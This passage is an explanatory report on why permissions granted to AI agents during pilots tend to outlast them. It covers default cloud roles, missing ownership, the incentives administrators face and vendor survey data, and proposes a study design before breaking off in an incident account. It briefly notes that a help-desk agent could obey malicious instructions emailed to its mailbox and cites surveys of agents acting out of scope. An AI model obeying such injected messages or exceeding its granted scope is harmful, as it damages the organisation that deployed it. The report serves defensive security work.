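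Sometimes the setup software grants broad access by default. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the starter toolkit for AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents. If the developer let the toolkit create the agent's role, the role covered resources across the whole AWS account. The agent could read the stored memories of every other AgentCore agent in the account, start those agents and download any packaged software stored there. The access Unit 42 describes doesn't include control over users and roles, so it falls short of full administrator privileges, but it is still far more than one trial agent needs.

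Unit 42 reported this to AWS in November 2025. AWS replied that the automatically created roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". It also added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing. That distinction is reasonable, but a pilot can easily cross from testing into production. The help-desk company calls its project a trial, but the agent is effectively in production because it resets the passwords of real employees.

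AWS has since changed its advice, but it is less clear how much the default has changed. AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit's guide, recommends a newer command-line tool for new projects, but the older toolkit still creates a role automatically if the developer doesn't name one. The guide's sample role leaves out the access to other agents' memories, but it lets the agent download packaged software from every repository in the account, as does one of the samples in *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime*. For production, *Runtime Permissions* advises replacing "every repository" with the name of the agent's own repository, a one-line change. The role that either tool creates may differ from these samples, so a developer who relies on the default should read the new role before the trial starts.

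### Small trials

Limiting a trial to a few users makes damage less likely but doesn't limit how bad it could be, so a small trial doesn't necessarily carry a small risk. Suppose 20 of a company's 400 employees take part. The agent reads perhaps a twentieth of the messages it would get after a full launch, so it has fewer chances to misunderstand one or obey a malicious one. But its administrator role covers all 400 accounts from the first day, so if something does go wrong, the damage could be as bad as after a full launch.

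The damage could also happen quickly because, as AWS points out, an agent can make thousands of requests in seconds. A person who misreads the list while cleaning up old accounts may notice after the first few complaints, but by then an agent could have deleted most of the directory.

Whether a small trial makes misuse less likely depends on who can write to the agent. If the help-desk mailbox accepts email from outside the company, anyone who knows the address can send the agent instructions, no matter how few employees are in the trial.

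A small trial reduces the expected harm and is a sensible way to start. Giving the agent a narrow role would reduce it further, by limiting both the likelihood of damage and its extent. A trial's small size is a poor reason not to restrict the role.

### A trial in an isolated copy

The case for broad access is strongest when the trial runs in an isolated copy of the systems, with no real data. The company sets up a second directory of invented employees, gives the agent the broadest role there and has its staff send made-up requests. Nobody has to predict which permissions the agent will need, and missing permissions don't delay the trial. If the agent deletes every account, the company loses only a directory it already planned to discard. A narrow role would add little protection, and the broad one lets staff see what the agent does when permissions don't restrict it.

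This defence fails if the agent can reach anything outside the copy. A test agent with the AgentCore role that Unit 42 described isn't isolated if it shares an AWS account with agents that do real work. A help-desk agent with a test directory but a real mailbox isn't isolated either, because it can still read employees' email and write to people. A forgotten key to a live system in the agent's configuration would also break the isolation.

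Administrator access in a test is also risky if somebody copies the real directory to make the test more realistic. The agent can't damage the original, but it can disclose whatever the copy contains, and deleting the copy afterwards won't undo the disclosure.

It's hard to tell how many pilots meet these conditions. In Baron's report, only 15% of respondents said their organisations didn't use agents in production environments, which might suggest that few organisations keep them in isolation. Even that 15% may include organisations with no agents to isolate, since 18% said in answer to another question that they had none.

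An isolated copy also lets the company test only some of what a pilot is meant to test. The company can check whether the agent resets the right password, but not whether Maria, writing from her phone in a hurry, gets back into her computer faster than she did before. To learn that, it has to let real employees use the agent, and then the argument for broad access no longer applies. The administrator will have to make a new grant in the real directory, because the old one works only in the copy. She could choose the Helpdesk Administrator role then, but she will be tempted to recreate the broad role because that's the one everybody has seen working.

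## Why the access is rarely removed

When the help-desk trial ends, someone has to remove the agent's role, key, consent and scanner account by hand. This might take the administrator an afternoon, yet a year later all four may still work. The explanation has five premises:

1. No event prompts anyone to remove an agent's access, because companies designed their processes for people who join, change jobs and leave.
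2. A pilot turns into ordinary use without a new approval.
3. The agent's owner moves on, or nobody ever named one.
4. Nobody can tell which permissions the agent still needs.
5. The person who could remove the access would bear the cost if something broke, but little of the cost of a breach.

These reasons don't all apply to every agent. A company that stops using its agent after the trial hasn't let the pilot gradually become a production system, and an administrator who has forgotten about the access isn't considering how removing it might affect her.

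### No event triggers removal

When an employee leaves, HR tells IT, and someone closes the account. Many companies have similar routines for people who join or change jobs, but agents don't join, change jobs or leave. In an example from SC Media, an agent used for a three-month data migration can keep its database access indefinitely if the company removes access only when a person leaves. The help-desk trial did end with an announcement from the IT manager, but it went to employees who wanted their passwords reset and wasn't connected to the directory.

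An agent that works through an employee's account can keep its access even when that employee changes jobs. Nudge Security, which monitors companies' use of AI tools, warns of this in Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (2026). If the IT manager moved to another department, the agent could keep reading the help-desk mailbox as long as his account had access to it.

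In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals about how they manage agents. Only 21% had a formal process for decommissioning them. *Autonomous, But Not Controlled* (Simko, 2026) reports that 52% had a process for creating or onboarding them. Simko writes for Token Security, a company that sells security for agents. The company paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Companies without a formal process may still remove access informally, so the 21% figure doesn't show how often access is removed. The gap between the two figures is better evidence, because the same people answered both questions and more than twice as many had a process for adding agents as for decommissioning them.

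A company's emergency procedure may also remove only part of an agent's access. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that revoking a compromised agent's session may leave its registration and trust relationships in place.

Periodic reviews could catch access that no event prompts anyone to remove. In the same survey, 68% said they review permissions periodically. A quarterly review would reach the help-desk grant within three months. But SC Media describes reviews in which managers receive lists of service accounts with no explanation of the agents behind them. At the help-desk company, such a list would show the nightly script's account with an administrator role and no mention of a trial.

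Research on employees gives a stronger reason to doubt that a missing event fully explains why access persists. *Is Perfect Access Control Possible?* (Schneier, 2009) reports that Eric Johnson of Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business counted 1,000 role changes in three months in a business group of 3,000 people. Agents lack events like these, but even with employees, companies almost never revoked access once they had granted it. In large formal organisations, Johnson could predict how long people had worked there from how much access they had.

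An event such as a job change is therefore not enough to get access removed when someone also has to work out which permissions to take away. IT can close a leaver's whole account, but an employee who changes jobs needs to keep some permissions and lose others. An agent from an abandoned pilot is more like the leaver, so an event would probably help more with that agent than with one whose job has changed.

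### The pilot turns into ordinary use

Suppose the help-desk trial goes well instead. Employees like the agent, so the IT manager makes no announcement on day 42. In week eight, he expands access to the agent from 20 employees to all 400. Nobody makes a new grant because the old one still works. The agent therefore keeps the broad role, which the administrator had accepted partly because the trial was short and small.

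ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* describes the same sequence. A team that wants to show an agent is useful connects it through an existing service account or key. The pilot goes into production with its original token still active, and the agent then gets broader permissions as it takes on new tasks. The writer is a co-founder of JumpCloud, which sells identity management, and he gives no figures for how often this happens.

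In a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 62% agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026). Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that organisations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". The 62% includes companies that added the safeguards a week later, and it covers AI tools in general. To test directly whether pilot access persists, someone would have to follow a group of pilots and count how many went into production without a fresh approval.

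The change can also happen one tool at a time. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that a company approves to read a calendar and later connects to email, files or payments. The agent can then do much more without any new code, so an approval process that covers only new code would miss the change. They recommend a new approval whenever someone adds a tool, but that rule would miss connections that employees make on their own. In a later Delinea survey, reported by Help Net Security, 76% of employees admitted to having bypassed approval at some point to use AI tools on work systems.

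Test access was outlasting its purpose before companies had AI agents. As an example of privilege creep, *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) cites a breach at Microsoft in which the attacker got in through an old test account and used its elevated privileges to create malicious applications.

 

Continued use is arguably a decision to let the agent keep resetting passwords, and if 400 employees rely on it, cutting it off on day 42 would have been a mistake. But the agent never needed the power to appoint administrators. A new approval would have been the obvious occasion for someone to ask which role it needs, although a committee that sees a working agent may approve whatever role it already has.

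### Nobody owns the agent

Tal Baron, the chief executive of Arrakis Security, says in Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) that when an agent falls out of use, "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". This is his interpretation, because his company measured inactivity by each agent's last recorded run, which doesn't show whether anyone owned the agent.

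The Cloud Security Alliance and Aembit also asked survey respondents who is responsible for agents' access. The main answers were security (28%), development or engineering (21%), IT (19%) and identity teams (9%), according to ITPro's *Over two-thirds of workers can’t identify actions taken by AI agents*. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) adds that some organisations reported no identifiable owner, and that 15% of respondents didn't know who is responsible when an agent does something unintended.

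The headline of that second article claims that at most companies nobody knows who owns agents' access, which is more than the figures show. The four departments add up to 77% of the answers. Different companies may give the job to different departments, and each may be clear about who has it. But giving the job to a department doesn't make a named person responsible. "IT" owns the help-desk agent because two people in IT set it up, and if both leave, their colleagues may not know that the agent still has access.

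Some platforms now require agents to have an owner. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft requires a sponsor for every agent identity in Entra ID, and that the sponsor is accountable for the agent's purpose and lifecycle decisions. This should make agents without an owner rarer, but the requirement, like Microsoft's limits on agents' roles, doesn't cover the ordinary service account in the help-desk example. The sponsor can also be a group, whose members may all assume that someone else is watching the agent.

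Even a named owner may not know enough to decide whether an agent should keep its access. According to SC Media, business staff often lack the technical knowledge to judge an agent's access, while security staff can judge how broad it is but not whether the business needs it. The IT manager knows whether employees still use the help-desk agent, and the administrator knows what its role allows, so they would have to talk to each other.

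Loss of ownership has more effect after the first few months, when whoever finds the access has to investigate what each part is for. It can't explain why the access survives those first months, when both people responsible for it still work there.

### Nobody can tell what the agent still needs

A company can often work out which permissions fixed software needs by analyzing its code. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) describes a task-management application whose five functions share six database permissions. Code analysis showed that each function needed only one of the six, so the permissions for each could be cut by 83.3%. An agent's code isn't enough to determine which permissions it needs, so a company has to look at what the agent has done.

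Records of use make it easy to find unused permissions. SecurityBuzz's *Why Enterprise Permissions Are AI's Most Dangerous Inheritance* describes an analysis of 2.4 million workers' permissions by Oso, which sells permission management for agents, and Cyera Research. Over 90 days, the workers didn't use 96% of their permissions. The data are about people rather than agents, and the figure doesn't mean a company could safely delete 96% of permissions, since some are for annual tasks.

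An agent that hasn't run recently may still be needed. Arrakis counts an agent as dormant if it hasn't run for 60 days, but Help Net Security notes that some agents run only once a quarter. Such an agent would count as dormant for about the last month of every quarter and then be needed again.

At the help-desk company, the shared account makes the records even harder to interpret. A new administrator who checks the account a year after the trial will see that it was active the previous night, because the nightly script still uses it. The script needs permission to create accounts, which it got from a narrower role before the trial. If that role still exists, removing the broad one is harmless. But if somebody deleted the narrower role because the broad one seemed to make it redundant, the script will fail and new employees won't be able to log in.

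Even specialists can be wrong about which credentials are in use. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes how engineers at Cloudflare, a large internet services provider, replaced the credentials of its storage service. They left out one option in a command, so the new credentials went to a development copy instead of the live service. Thinking the live service had switched over, they deleted the old credentials, which it was still using. For 67 minutes, customers couldn't save anything to the service, and about 35% of attempts to read from it failed.

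This routine replacement had nothing to do with a pilot, but it shows why people hesitate to delete a credential. It also shows that their uncertainty is often avoidable. Cloudflare had no record of which credential the live service was using. After the incident, it started logging part of the credential's ID, and its engineers now have to confirm that the new credential is in use before they delete the old one. The help-desk company could have avoided most of its uncertainty by giving the agent its own account.

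When an abandoned pilot has its own account, nobody has to work out which permissions the agent still needs, because it doesn't need any.

### The cost of removing it

Suppose the administrator does remember the access and has to decide whether to remove it. The figures here are invented. If she keeps it, there is a 0.1% chance each month of a breach that costs the organisation $2 million, and she bears 1% of that loss. If she removes it, the work costs $500, and there is a 20% chance of breaking something, which costs another $5,000. She bears the whole cost of removal. Her share of these costs stands for things like a lost day of other work, angry colleagues and damage to her reputation.

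| Expected cost over one year | To the organisation | To the administrator |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the access | 12 × 0.1% × $2,000,000 = $24,000 | 1% × $24,000 = $240 |
| Remove the access | $500 + 20% × $5,000 = $1,500 | $1,500 |

The risk costs the organisation $2,000 a month, so removing the access would pay for itself in a little over three weeks. Her own share of the risk is only $20 a month, so removal would take 75 months to pay off for her. She could therefore leave the access in place even if she understood the danger.

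The next table shows how much each assumption would have to change, with the others held fixed, for removing the access to become cheaper for her than keeping it.

| Assumption | Invented figure | She is better off removing the access if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Her share of the cost of a breach | 1% | Above 6.25% |
| Monthly chance of a breach | 0.1% | Above 0.625% |
| Cost of a breach | $2 million | Above $12.5 million |
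| Her share of the cost of removal | 100% | Below 16% |

Even if removal carried no risk of breakage, she would still face $500 of work to avoid a risk that costs her $240, so she would leave the role in place. But suppose she could switch the role off in a few minutes and switch it back on if someone complained. If the work then cost $50 and a breakage $500, removal would cost her $150 on average, which is less than $240, and she would do it.

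The organisation, too, would be better off keeping the access if a breakage cost more than $117,500 or the monthly chance of a breach were below about 1 in 16,000. Some breakages certainly cost that much. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces the company's worst outage since 2019 to a change in database permissions. To control access more precisely, the change gave users explicit access to tables that they could already reach indirectly. As a side effect, a routine query returned duplicate rows, which doubled the size of a configuration file. The file then exceeded the limit set in the software that handles customers' traffic, and the software failed. It took about three hours to get most traffic flowing again. Nobody was removing access in this case, but the outage gives engineers a good reason to be careful with permissions that seem to work.

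There is some evidence from phone apps that people leave access in place for fear of breaking something. *Stuck in the Permissions With You* (2023) reports that app developers, in interviews and surveys, had several reasons to add permissions but rarely one to remove them. Some didn't try to remove a permission because they feared it would crash a working app. Others misunderstood what the permissions covered and added extra ones to avoid errors, so fear of breakage is only part of the explanation.

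The 1% is probably the weakest assumption. An administrator who might lose her job after a breach could easily feel that she bears more than 6.25% of its cost. She may also bear less than the full cost of a breakage if her colleagues are understanding.

The incentives also can't be decisive by themselves, because administrators face similar ones when an employee leaves and still close the account. Closing it can break something, and if it stayed open, the company would bear most of the harm from a breach. Administrators close it because HR has asked them to, and they would get into trouble for ignoring the request. The downsides for the administrator matter most when nobody has asked her to remove access, as is usual when a pilot ends.

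A company could try to change the incentives. *Managing Information Access in Data-Rich Enterprises with Escalation and Incentives* (Zhao and Johnson, 2010) uses game theory to study a scheme in which employees can extend their own access and the firm audits them afterwards. It finds that combining controls with incentives can align employees' self-interest with the firm's profit. The model is about people who use access rather than people who remove it, but the idea carries over. Penalties would change the administrator's decision only if she felt a $2 million breach as a personal loss of more than $125,000. It would be easier to promise that a broken script won't count against her and to give her time for the work. An end date would help more, because the access would then expire if she did nothing.

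### Pressure to keep the access

The administrator's manager may also want the agent to keep running. The most detailed figures on this come from *Uncovering the Hidden Risks of the AI Race*, which Delinea published in March 2026 and Help Net Security covered in May in *The hidden risk of non-human identities in AI adoption*. For the report, the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 2,001 IT decision-makers in seven countries, all of whom were using or piloting AI. Delinea, which commissioned the survey, sells the kind of temporary access that would replace standing access.

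| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Security teams face pressure to loosen access controls for AI-driven automation | 90% |
| Standing access is necessary to meet uptime expectations | 74% |
| Standing access increases risk | 73% |
| Security teams often accept standing access under operational pressure | 68% |
| The organisation lacks viable alternatives to standing access | 59% |

The 90% includes respondents who reported any pressure, and only about one in five respondents called it strong. Some pressure is likely wherever a security team can delay a project, so the smaller figure is more informative.

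Of the respondents, 74% agreed that standing access is necessary for uptime and 73% that it increases risk, so at least 47% must have agreed with both. Thinking the access is harmless can't be their reason for keeping it. Their answers fit the explanation that people knowingly accept a risk to avoid a breakage, but they would also fit a sound judgement that outages are worse than the added risk.

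When Delinea asked for the single biggest barrier to reducing standing access, 15% of respondents chose a lack of viable alternatives. Performance or reliability came first with 25%, followed by business expectations for speed with 18%. Most people who say they lack alternatives therefore seem to be more concerned about something else, and a new product might not persuade them to give up standing access.

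Delinea also asked what happens when security requirements conflict with speed. Fewer than a third of respondents said that their organisation consistently enforces the requirements, while about a quarter said that it temporarily disables controls or grants standing privileges. Delinea combines disabled controls and standing privileges into one figure because, it argues, people rarely restore controls they have temporarily disabled. Gerald Auger, a security specialist whom it interviewed, says from experience that nobody ever switches them back on. The survey did not measure how many controls were restored, so the combined figure rests on Delinea's assumption and is not direct evidence that temporary measures become permanent.

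These questions group agents with older kinds of software accounts and don't separate pilots from established systems. The survey also records what IT decision-makers believe about uptime but doesn't measure whether systems with standing access fail less often.

### When standing access is a reasonable choice

The belief about uptime is correct for some agents. An agent that has to disconnect infected computers at three in the morning can't wait for someone to wake up and approve its access. Automatic approval would be faster, but it adds another system that can fail, and if it does, every agent that depends on it stops working.

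Access that ends unexpectedly can also cause an outage. In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), a network administrator describes a major outage caused by an agent using an expired credential, which nobody knew about. The administrator's company had almost no audit trail for software accounts, which made the cause hard to find. This is one person's account, from a survey by 1Password, which sells tools for managing credentials. Still, a team that has been through such an outage will be tempted to give its next agent a credential that never expires.

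To protect uptime, people may grant an agent more access than it needs. If the company adopts the help-desk agent, a standing Helpdesk Administrator role is reasonable, because employees forget their passwords at all hours. But the agent never needs to appoint administrators. If the company drops the agent, uptime is no longer a reason to keep any of its access.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a narrow role limits the cost of a breach to $100,000. Keeping the access then costs the organisation $1,200 a year, which is less than the $1,500 it would cost to remove it, even before counting the value of the agent's work. If removing the broad role would certainly stop the agent, keeping it for a year would be justified only if the stoppage would cost more than $23,500 and no narrower role would do.

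In Tuck School of Business' *A Longer Leash*, Johnson makes a more general case for generous access. He calls the rule of least access "broken everywhere" and says organisations waste enormous effort on it. He and Zhao would let employees extend their own access without a slow approval process, then audit what they did and penalise abuse. They exclude a firm's most sensitive information, and control over everyone's account should surely be excluded too. Their scheme also depends on penalties, which work on people, so an agent would need an owner whom the company could penalise.

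The directory doesn't show whether a standing role is deliberate or forgotten. To tell the difference, a company needs a record of who chose the role, which task requires it, why temporary access wouldn't work and what would change the decision. For the help-desk agent, the record might name the IT manager and explain that employees need password resets at night, when nobody is available to approve them. It would state that the agent may hold only the Helpdesk Administrator role, and only while the company uses the agent. If the company later stopped using the agent, anyone who read the record could see that the access was no longer needed.

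A record that gives only "uptime" as the reason for keeping the access would be little better than no record, because nobody could tell when that reason had stopped applying. The IT manager should be able to name what would fail without the access and roughly how much that failure would cost.

Delinea sells an alternative to standing access, but concedes that standing access will probably remain the realistic baseline for most organisations. Auger says he would "count it as a win" if organisations just had an inventory of the identities with standing access. An inventory would be a start, but it wouldn't record why anyone granted the access. At the help-desk company, it would list the administrator role next to the nightly script's account, and a new administrator might well conclude that the script needs the role.

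## How common lasting agent access is

Surveys measure what people believe about their AI agents' access, which can differ from the access the agents actually have. A year after the trial, the help-desk company's IT manager might sincerely tell a pollster that its agents have no more access than they need, because he ended the trial himself. But the directory still lists the administrator role. Logs would show the role, but the large published measurements of permissions mostly cover employees and scripts rather than AI agents.

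### What security leaders report

Three surveys from the second half of 2026 come closest to the subject, and a company that sells access controls or agent security published each of them. Delinea (2026) announced its results on 29 September. The analyst firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) ran another for Cequence Security, which published it in August and summarised it in Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research*. JumpCloud's figures appear in a post on its blog by Krishna (2026), *Are Your AI Agents Carrying More Access Than Your Admins?*

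| Sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinea | 2,254 IT leaders in eight countries, plus 2,250 employees | Does the organisation have an automatic way to remove AI access when a session ends? | 42% of IT leaders have none |
| Delinea | The same IT leaders | Can they trace AI access to sensitive data to whoever authorised it? | 36% always can |
| Cequence Security | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | Do they give agents only least-privilege access? | 33% do |
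| Cequence Security | The same leaders | Are they confident that agents don't have more access than they need? | 94% are |
| JumpCloud | Not stated | Do they rely on keys and tokens that never expire for their agents? | 49% do |
| JumpCloud | Not stated | Do they use just-in-time access for agents' sensitive actions? | 26% do |

The 42% figure comes from Help Net Security and is not in Delinea's announcement. It concerns sessions, and the help-desk agent's session might end every hour during the trial. A company could truthfully report no automatic removal at the end of a session even if all its grants expire on day 42, or if it removes everything by hand on the last afternoon of each trial. But a company with automatic removal may not have applied it to the agent that somebody set up in a hurry.

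Delinea's 36% matters because anyone who finds an old access grant needs someone to ask about it. But a company that can trace nine events in ten would have to answer no, because the question was whether it can "always" do so.

*65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) gives more exact EMA results: 32.7% of respondents provisioned agents with least privilege, and 94% were "at least somewhat confident" about their agents' access. So at least 61% were confident without provisioning least privilege. Some of them may be right, because "somewhat confident" is a mild claim. Cequence says the other two-thirds have broad standing permissions that are reviewed periodically, rarely or never, which groups companies that review access quarterly with those that never do.

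JumpCloud's figures are the hardest to use. Without the question's wording, it is unclear whether the 49% have unexpiring keys for all their agents or for just one. Krishna's claim that everyone outside the 26% leaves standing privileges in place around the clock doesn't follow, because a company can also forbid its agents from taking sensitive actions or have a person carry them out.

The results closest to measuring how long access lasts, 42% and 49%, make it plausible that many organisations have agents whose access would continue until somebody ended it, but they don't show how often somebody does.

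### How much the wording matters

Sponsors often help write the questions, as Aembit did for the survey on agents' identities. The Cloud Security Alliance discloses that Zenity, which sells agent security, paid for another survey, of 445 IT and security professionals in late 2025, and helped develop the questionnaire. The numbers may be accurate, but the sponsor influences what people are asked and usually which answers get attention.

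Delinea (2026) surveyed 1,000 senior finance and finance technology leaders in the US and UK and published the results on 27 October. According to its announcement, "a sizable share" reported agents that kept operating after the person who deployed them had left. This is one of the few findings anywhere about agents outlasting the people responsible for them, but the announcement gives no percentage for it, as it does for most of the others.

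Small differences in wording can change a survey result considerably. Help Net Security reports that in the survey of 1,100 decision-makers on deploying AI before the safeguards, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The EMA survey found that 3% of organisations had agents with shared or inherited credentials, while 43% of respondents in the Aembit survey said that agents use shared service accounts. EMA asked about the organisation's policy on agent identities, whereas Aembit let respondents choose several kinds of identity.

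There is a similar gap in how many organisations review access. Sophos, a security company, surveyed 5,000 organisations in 17 countries and found that 34% regularly audit or rotate service accounts and other non-human identities. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% said they periodically review agents' permissions.

Respondents can also be wrong about their own organisations. In the EMA survey, 47% lacked a reliable inventory of their agents. People can't report access they don't know about, so surveys probably undercount lasting access, especially forgotten grants. The sponsor's interest in finding a problem biases results towards overcounting, and there's no obvious way to correct for both.

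In the press article *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, Alger (2026) misreports EMA's share of organisations as a share of agents. The two can differ widely. Suppose one company has two agents, both with least privilege, and two other companies have 50 agents each, all with broad access. A third of the companies use least privilege, but only 2% of the agents have it.

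### What logs show

Oso and Cyera analyzed data from real applications, rather than a questionnaire, and found that workers used less than 4% of their permissions in 90 days. According to Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), the 2.4 million users held 3.6 billion permissions, an average of 1,500 each.

Oso counts each action on a type of resource as one permission, so someone who may read 500 sales records has fully used that permission after reading one. By this method, the help-desk agent would have fully used its permission to reset passwords after resetting Maria's, even though it can reset them for 400 accounts. The 4% therefore leaves out how many records or accounts each permission covers, which is a large part of what makes access broad. Oso measures this separately by counting how many records people open.

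The finding applies most directly to agents that work through an employee's account, since they inherit that employee's unused permissions. It applies less well to agents with their own accounts, because someone has to choose those permissions. Oso counts services and AI agents as users, but its headline result is about "corporate workers" and doesn't separate agents from people.

Cloud account permissions may be a closer comparison, since many of those accounts belong to software. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis that found identities across several cloud platforms used only 1% of their permissions.

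The study of 447,000 GitHub workflows is older, from 2022, but it appeared at an academic security conference, and a workflow is at least software that acts with its own permissions. The 99.8% figure is the share of workflows with at least one excess permission, so having one counts the same as having dozens. A share so close to 100% suggests that most people kept the default permissions, though this is a guess. If so, an agent whose setup software creates its role could easily end up with excess permissions too.

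All of these measurements show how broad access is, not how long it has lasted. A permission that nobody has used for 90 days may be three months old or ten years old, and the organisation may have meant it to be permanent. Recent use doesn't show that an agent still needs its access either, because the activity may come from something else, such as the nightly script that shares the agent's account.

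### Whether broad access leads to more incidents

Teleport, which sells identity products for infrastructure, claims that companies with over-privileged AI have 4.5 times as many incidents. Its survey, *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026), found an incident rate of 76% among organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed and 17% among those whose AI systems had access that suited the task. A research firm interviewed 205 infrastructure security leaders by telephone for the survey in December 2025, all of them in the US, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates*.

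Teleport doesn't give the sizes of the two groups, but we can estimate them from the overall rate of 59%. If *p* is the share of over-privileged organisations, then 76*p* + 17(1 − *p*) = 59, so *p* is about 71%. The groups would then have about 146 and 59 members, and the 17% would be about ten organisations. With so few, the true ratio between the two rates could be anywhere from about 2.5 to 8, even if the sample were random, but a gap this large is still unlikely to be due to chance.

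The 71% also nearly matches the 70% who said their AI systems have more access than a person would get for the same job. Teleport may have used that answer to form the groups. If so, "over-privileged" means less than it seems to, because an agent can have more access than a person and still need all of it.

The incident figures include suspected incidents. Of all respondents, 35% had a confirmed AI-related incident and 24% only suspected one. Respondents who think their company's AI has too much access may be quicker to blame it when something breaks. But even if every suspected incident was in the over-privileged group and none was real, that group's rate would fall to about 42%, still 2.5 times the other group's.

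Industry can't explain the whole gap either. Incident rates ranged from 36% in media and entertainment to 84% in financial services. If access made no difference within an industry, each group's rate would be an average of the industry rates and could not be below 36%, but one group's rate was 17%. Confidence can't explain the whole gap for the same reason, since 72% of the organisations that were confident in their AI deployment had an incident, compared with 33% of the rest.

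The report doesn't account for the number of AI systems at each company, which is a more serious problem. A company with 200 agents has more chances than a company with two to give one of them too much access, and more chances to have an incident. This could produce a large gap even if narrowing an agent's access prevented no incidents.

Incidents could also explain the reports of broad access, because investigating an incident can reveal that the agent had more access than it needed. A company that has had no incident may never check, and its security chief may tell the interviewer that access is fine. Teleport asked about incidents and access in a single interview, so the answers don't show which came first.

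In its announcement, Teleport (2026) calls the scope of access the "strongest predictor" of security outcomes. Pitts (2026) goes further in *2026 Research*, a post on Teleport's blog, and claims that least privilege "decreases incident rates by 4.5x". In SC Media's *The real crisis*, Teleport's chief executive also recommends least privilege as the security measure with the highest return.

Least privilege very likely prevents some harm, since an agent can't delete a directory it has no permission to change. But a company that narrows its agents' roles has no reason to expect its incident rate to fall to 17%. Measuring the drop would require narrowing access for a randomly chosen half of a company's agents and comparing the two halves. That experiment would still test only the breadth of access, and Teleport's comparison doesn't measure the effect of access that outlasts its purpose either.

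### Counting the grants that outlast a pilot

None of these surveys or measurements gives the share of pilot access grants that outlast their pilot. EMA comes closest, with its finding that organisations had paused indefinitely or discontinued some 30% of agentic AI pilots. Cequence Security says that "many" of these had credentials nobody cleaned up, and SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) changes "many" to "most". Neither gives a count or covers pilots that turned into ordinary use.

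To measure the share of temporary grants that persist, a study would have to start with new pilots. A search for old grants would mostly find long-lived ones, because those removed promptly would no longer be there. The data on leaked AWS keys has the same limitation.

Researchers could recruit 60 organisations of different sizes, without going through a seller of access controls, and include every agent pilot that starts there within six months. Five pilots per organisation would give a sample of 300. If half of those pilots still had working access after 90 days, the sampling error would be about six percentage points either way if the pilots were independent. The actual error would be somewhat larger because pilots at the same organisation tend to have similar outcomes.

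The researchers would not be able to rely only on the organisations' own lists of pilots. In the EMA survey, 53% of respondents had an automated inventory of agents, 18% kept one by hand and 28% had only a partial one, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*. The researchers would also have to search purchase records and the logs of new roles, keys and consents. They would record each grant's purpose and planned end on the first day, because people might later have a reason to remember the plan differently.

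The measurement period starts when the pilot ends, either on the planned date or on the day of an earlier decision to stop or adopt the agent. For pilots without a planned end date, researchers should choose a substitute in advance, such as 90 days after the pilot began, and report those results separately.

From then on, the researchers check every day whether each role, key, consent and agent-created account still works. A grant counts as ended when it expires, when someone removes it, or when someone reviews its permissions and approves it for ordinary use. Without the last rule, an adopted agent that rightly keeps a Helpdesk Administrator role would look like a failure. The researchers still need to separate the results for adopted and rejected agents, because a rejected agent needs no access.

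The result is a survival curve, which shows what share of the grants still work without a new approval at each point after the pilot. In an invented example with 200 grants, an organisation with ten working grants leaves the study after day 30.

| Time since the pilot ended | Grants under observation | Grants that end | Share still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last day of the pilot | 200 | 80 | 120/200 = 60% |
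| Days 1 to 30 | 120 | 30 | 60% × 90/120 = 45% |
| Days 31 to 90 | 80 | 20 | 45% × 60/80 = 34% |

This calculation, the Kaplan–Meier method, includes the ten missing grants for as long as the researchers could observe them. Counting them as removed would give 30% at day 90, and counting them as still working would give 35%. The method assumes that the organisation didn't leave because of how it handled access, which might be false if that handling embarrassed it.

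Organisations that know they are being watched may also remove more leftover access than usual. Researchers could avoid this by using logs of finished pilots, but some of those logs would be gone, and researchers would have to reconstruct people's intentions from tickets and emails.

In a live study, the researchers couldn't ethically watch a rejected agent hold an administrator role for a year without telling anyone. If they warned the organisation at day 90 and stopped counting that grant, the curve after day 90 would describe only the less dangerous grants.

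## Incidents involving access that was too broad or lasted too long

Nobody has followed a group of pilots to see what their leftover access leads to, so the main evidence of harm comes from incidents that companies have made public. Three questions help to compare the six incidents here: did anyone mean the access to be temporary, did it outlast its purpose, and would an end date have prevented the harm? None of the incidents involves an administrator role left over from a formal pilot of an AI agent, so each only partly resembles the help-desk example.

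### An employee approves "Allow All"

In June 2025, Context AI released an office suite in which AI agents made presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Anyone could sign up and let the agents act in their other applications. At least one employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, signed up with a work account and approved "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer of Context AI, and neither company describes the sign-up as part of a pilot. It seems to have been one person trying or using the product.

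According to Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), an intruder got into the company's AWS environment in March 2026. Context AI brought in a forensic firm, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the environment and the office suite. In April it learned, partly from information Vercel provided, that the intruder had probably also taken some users' OAuth tokens. One of these tokens appears to have let the intruder into Vercel's Google Workspace, Google's email and file service for companies.

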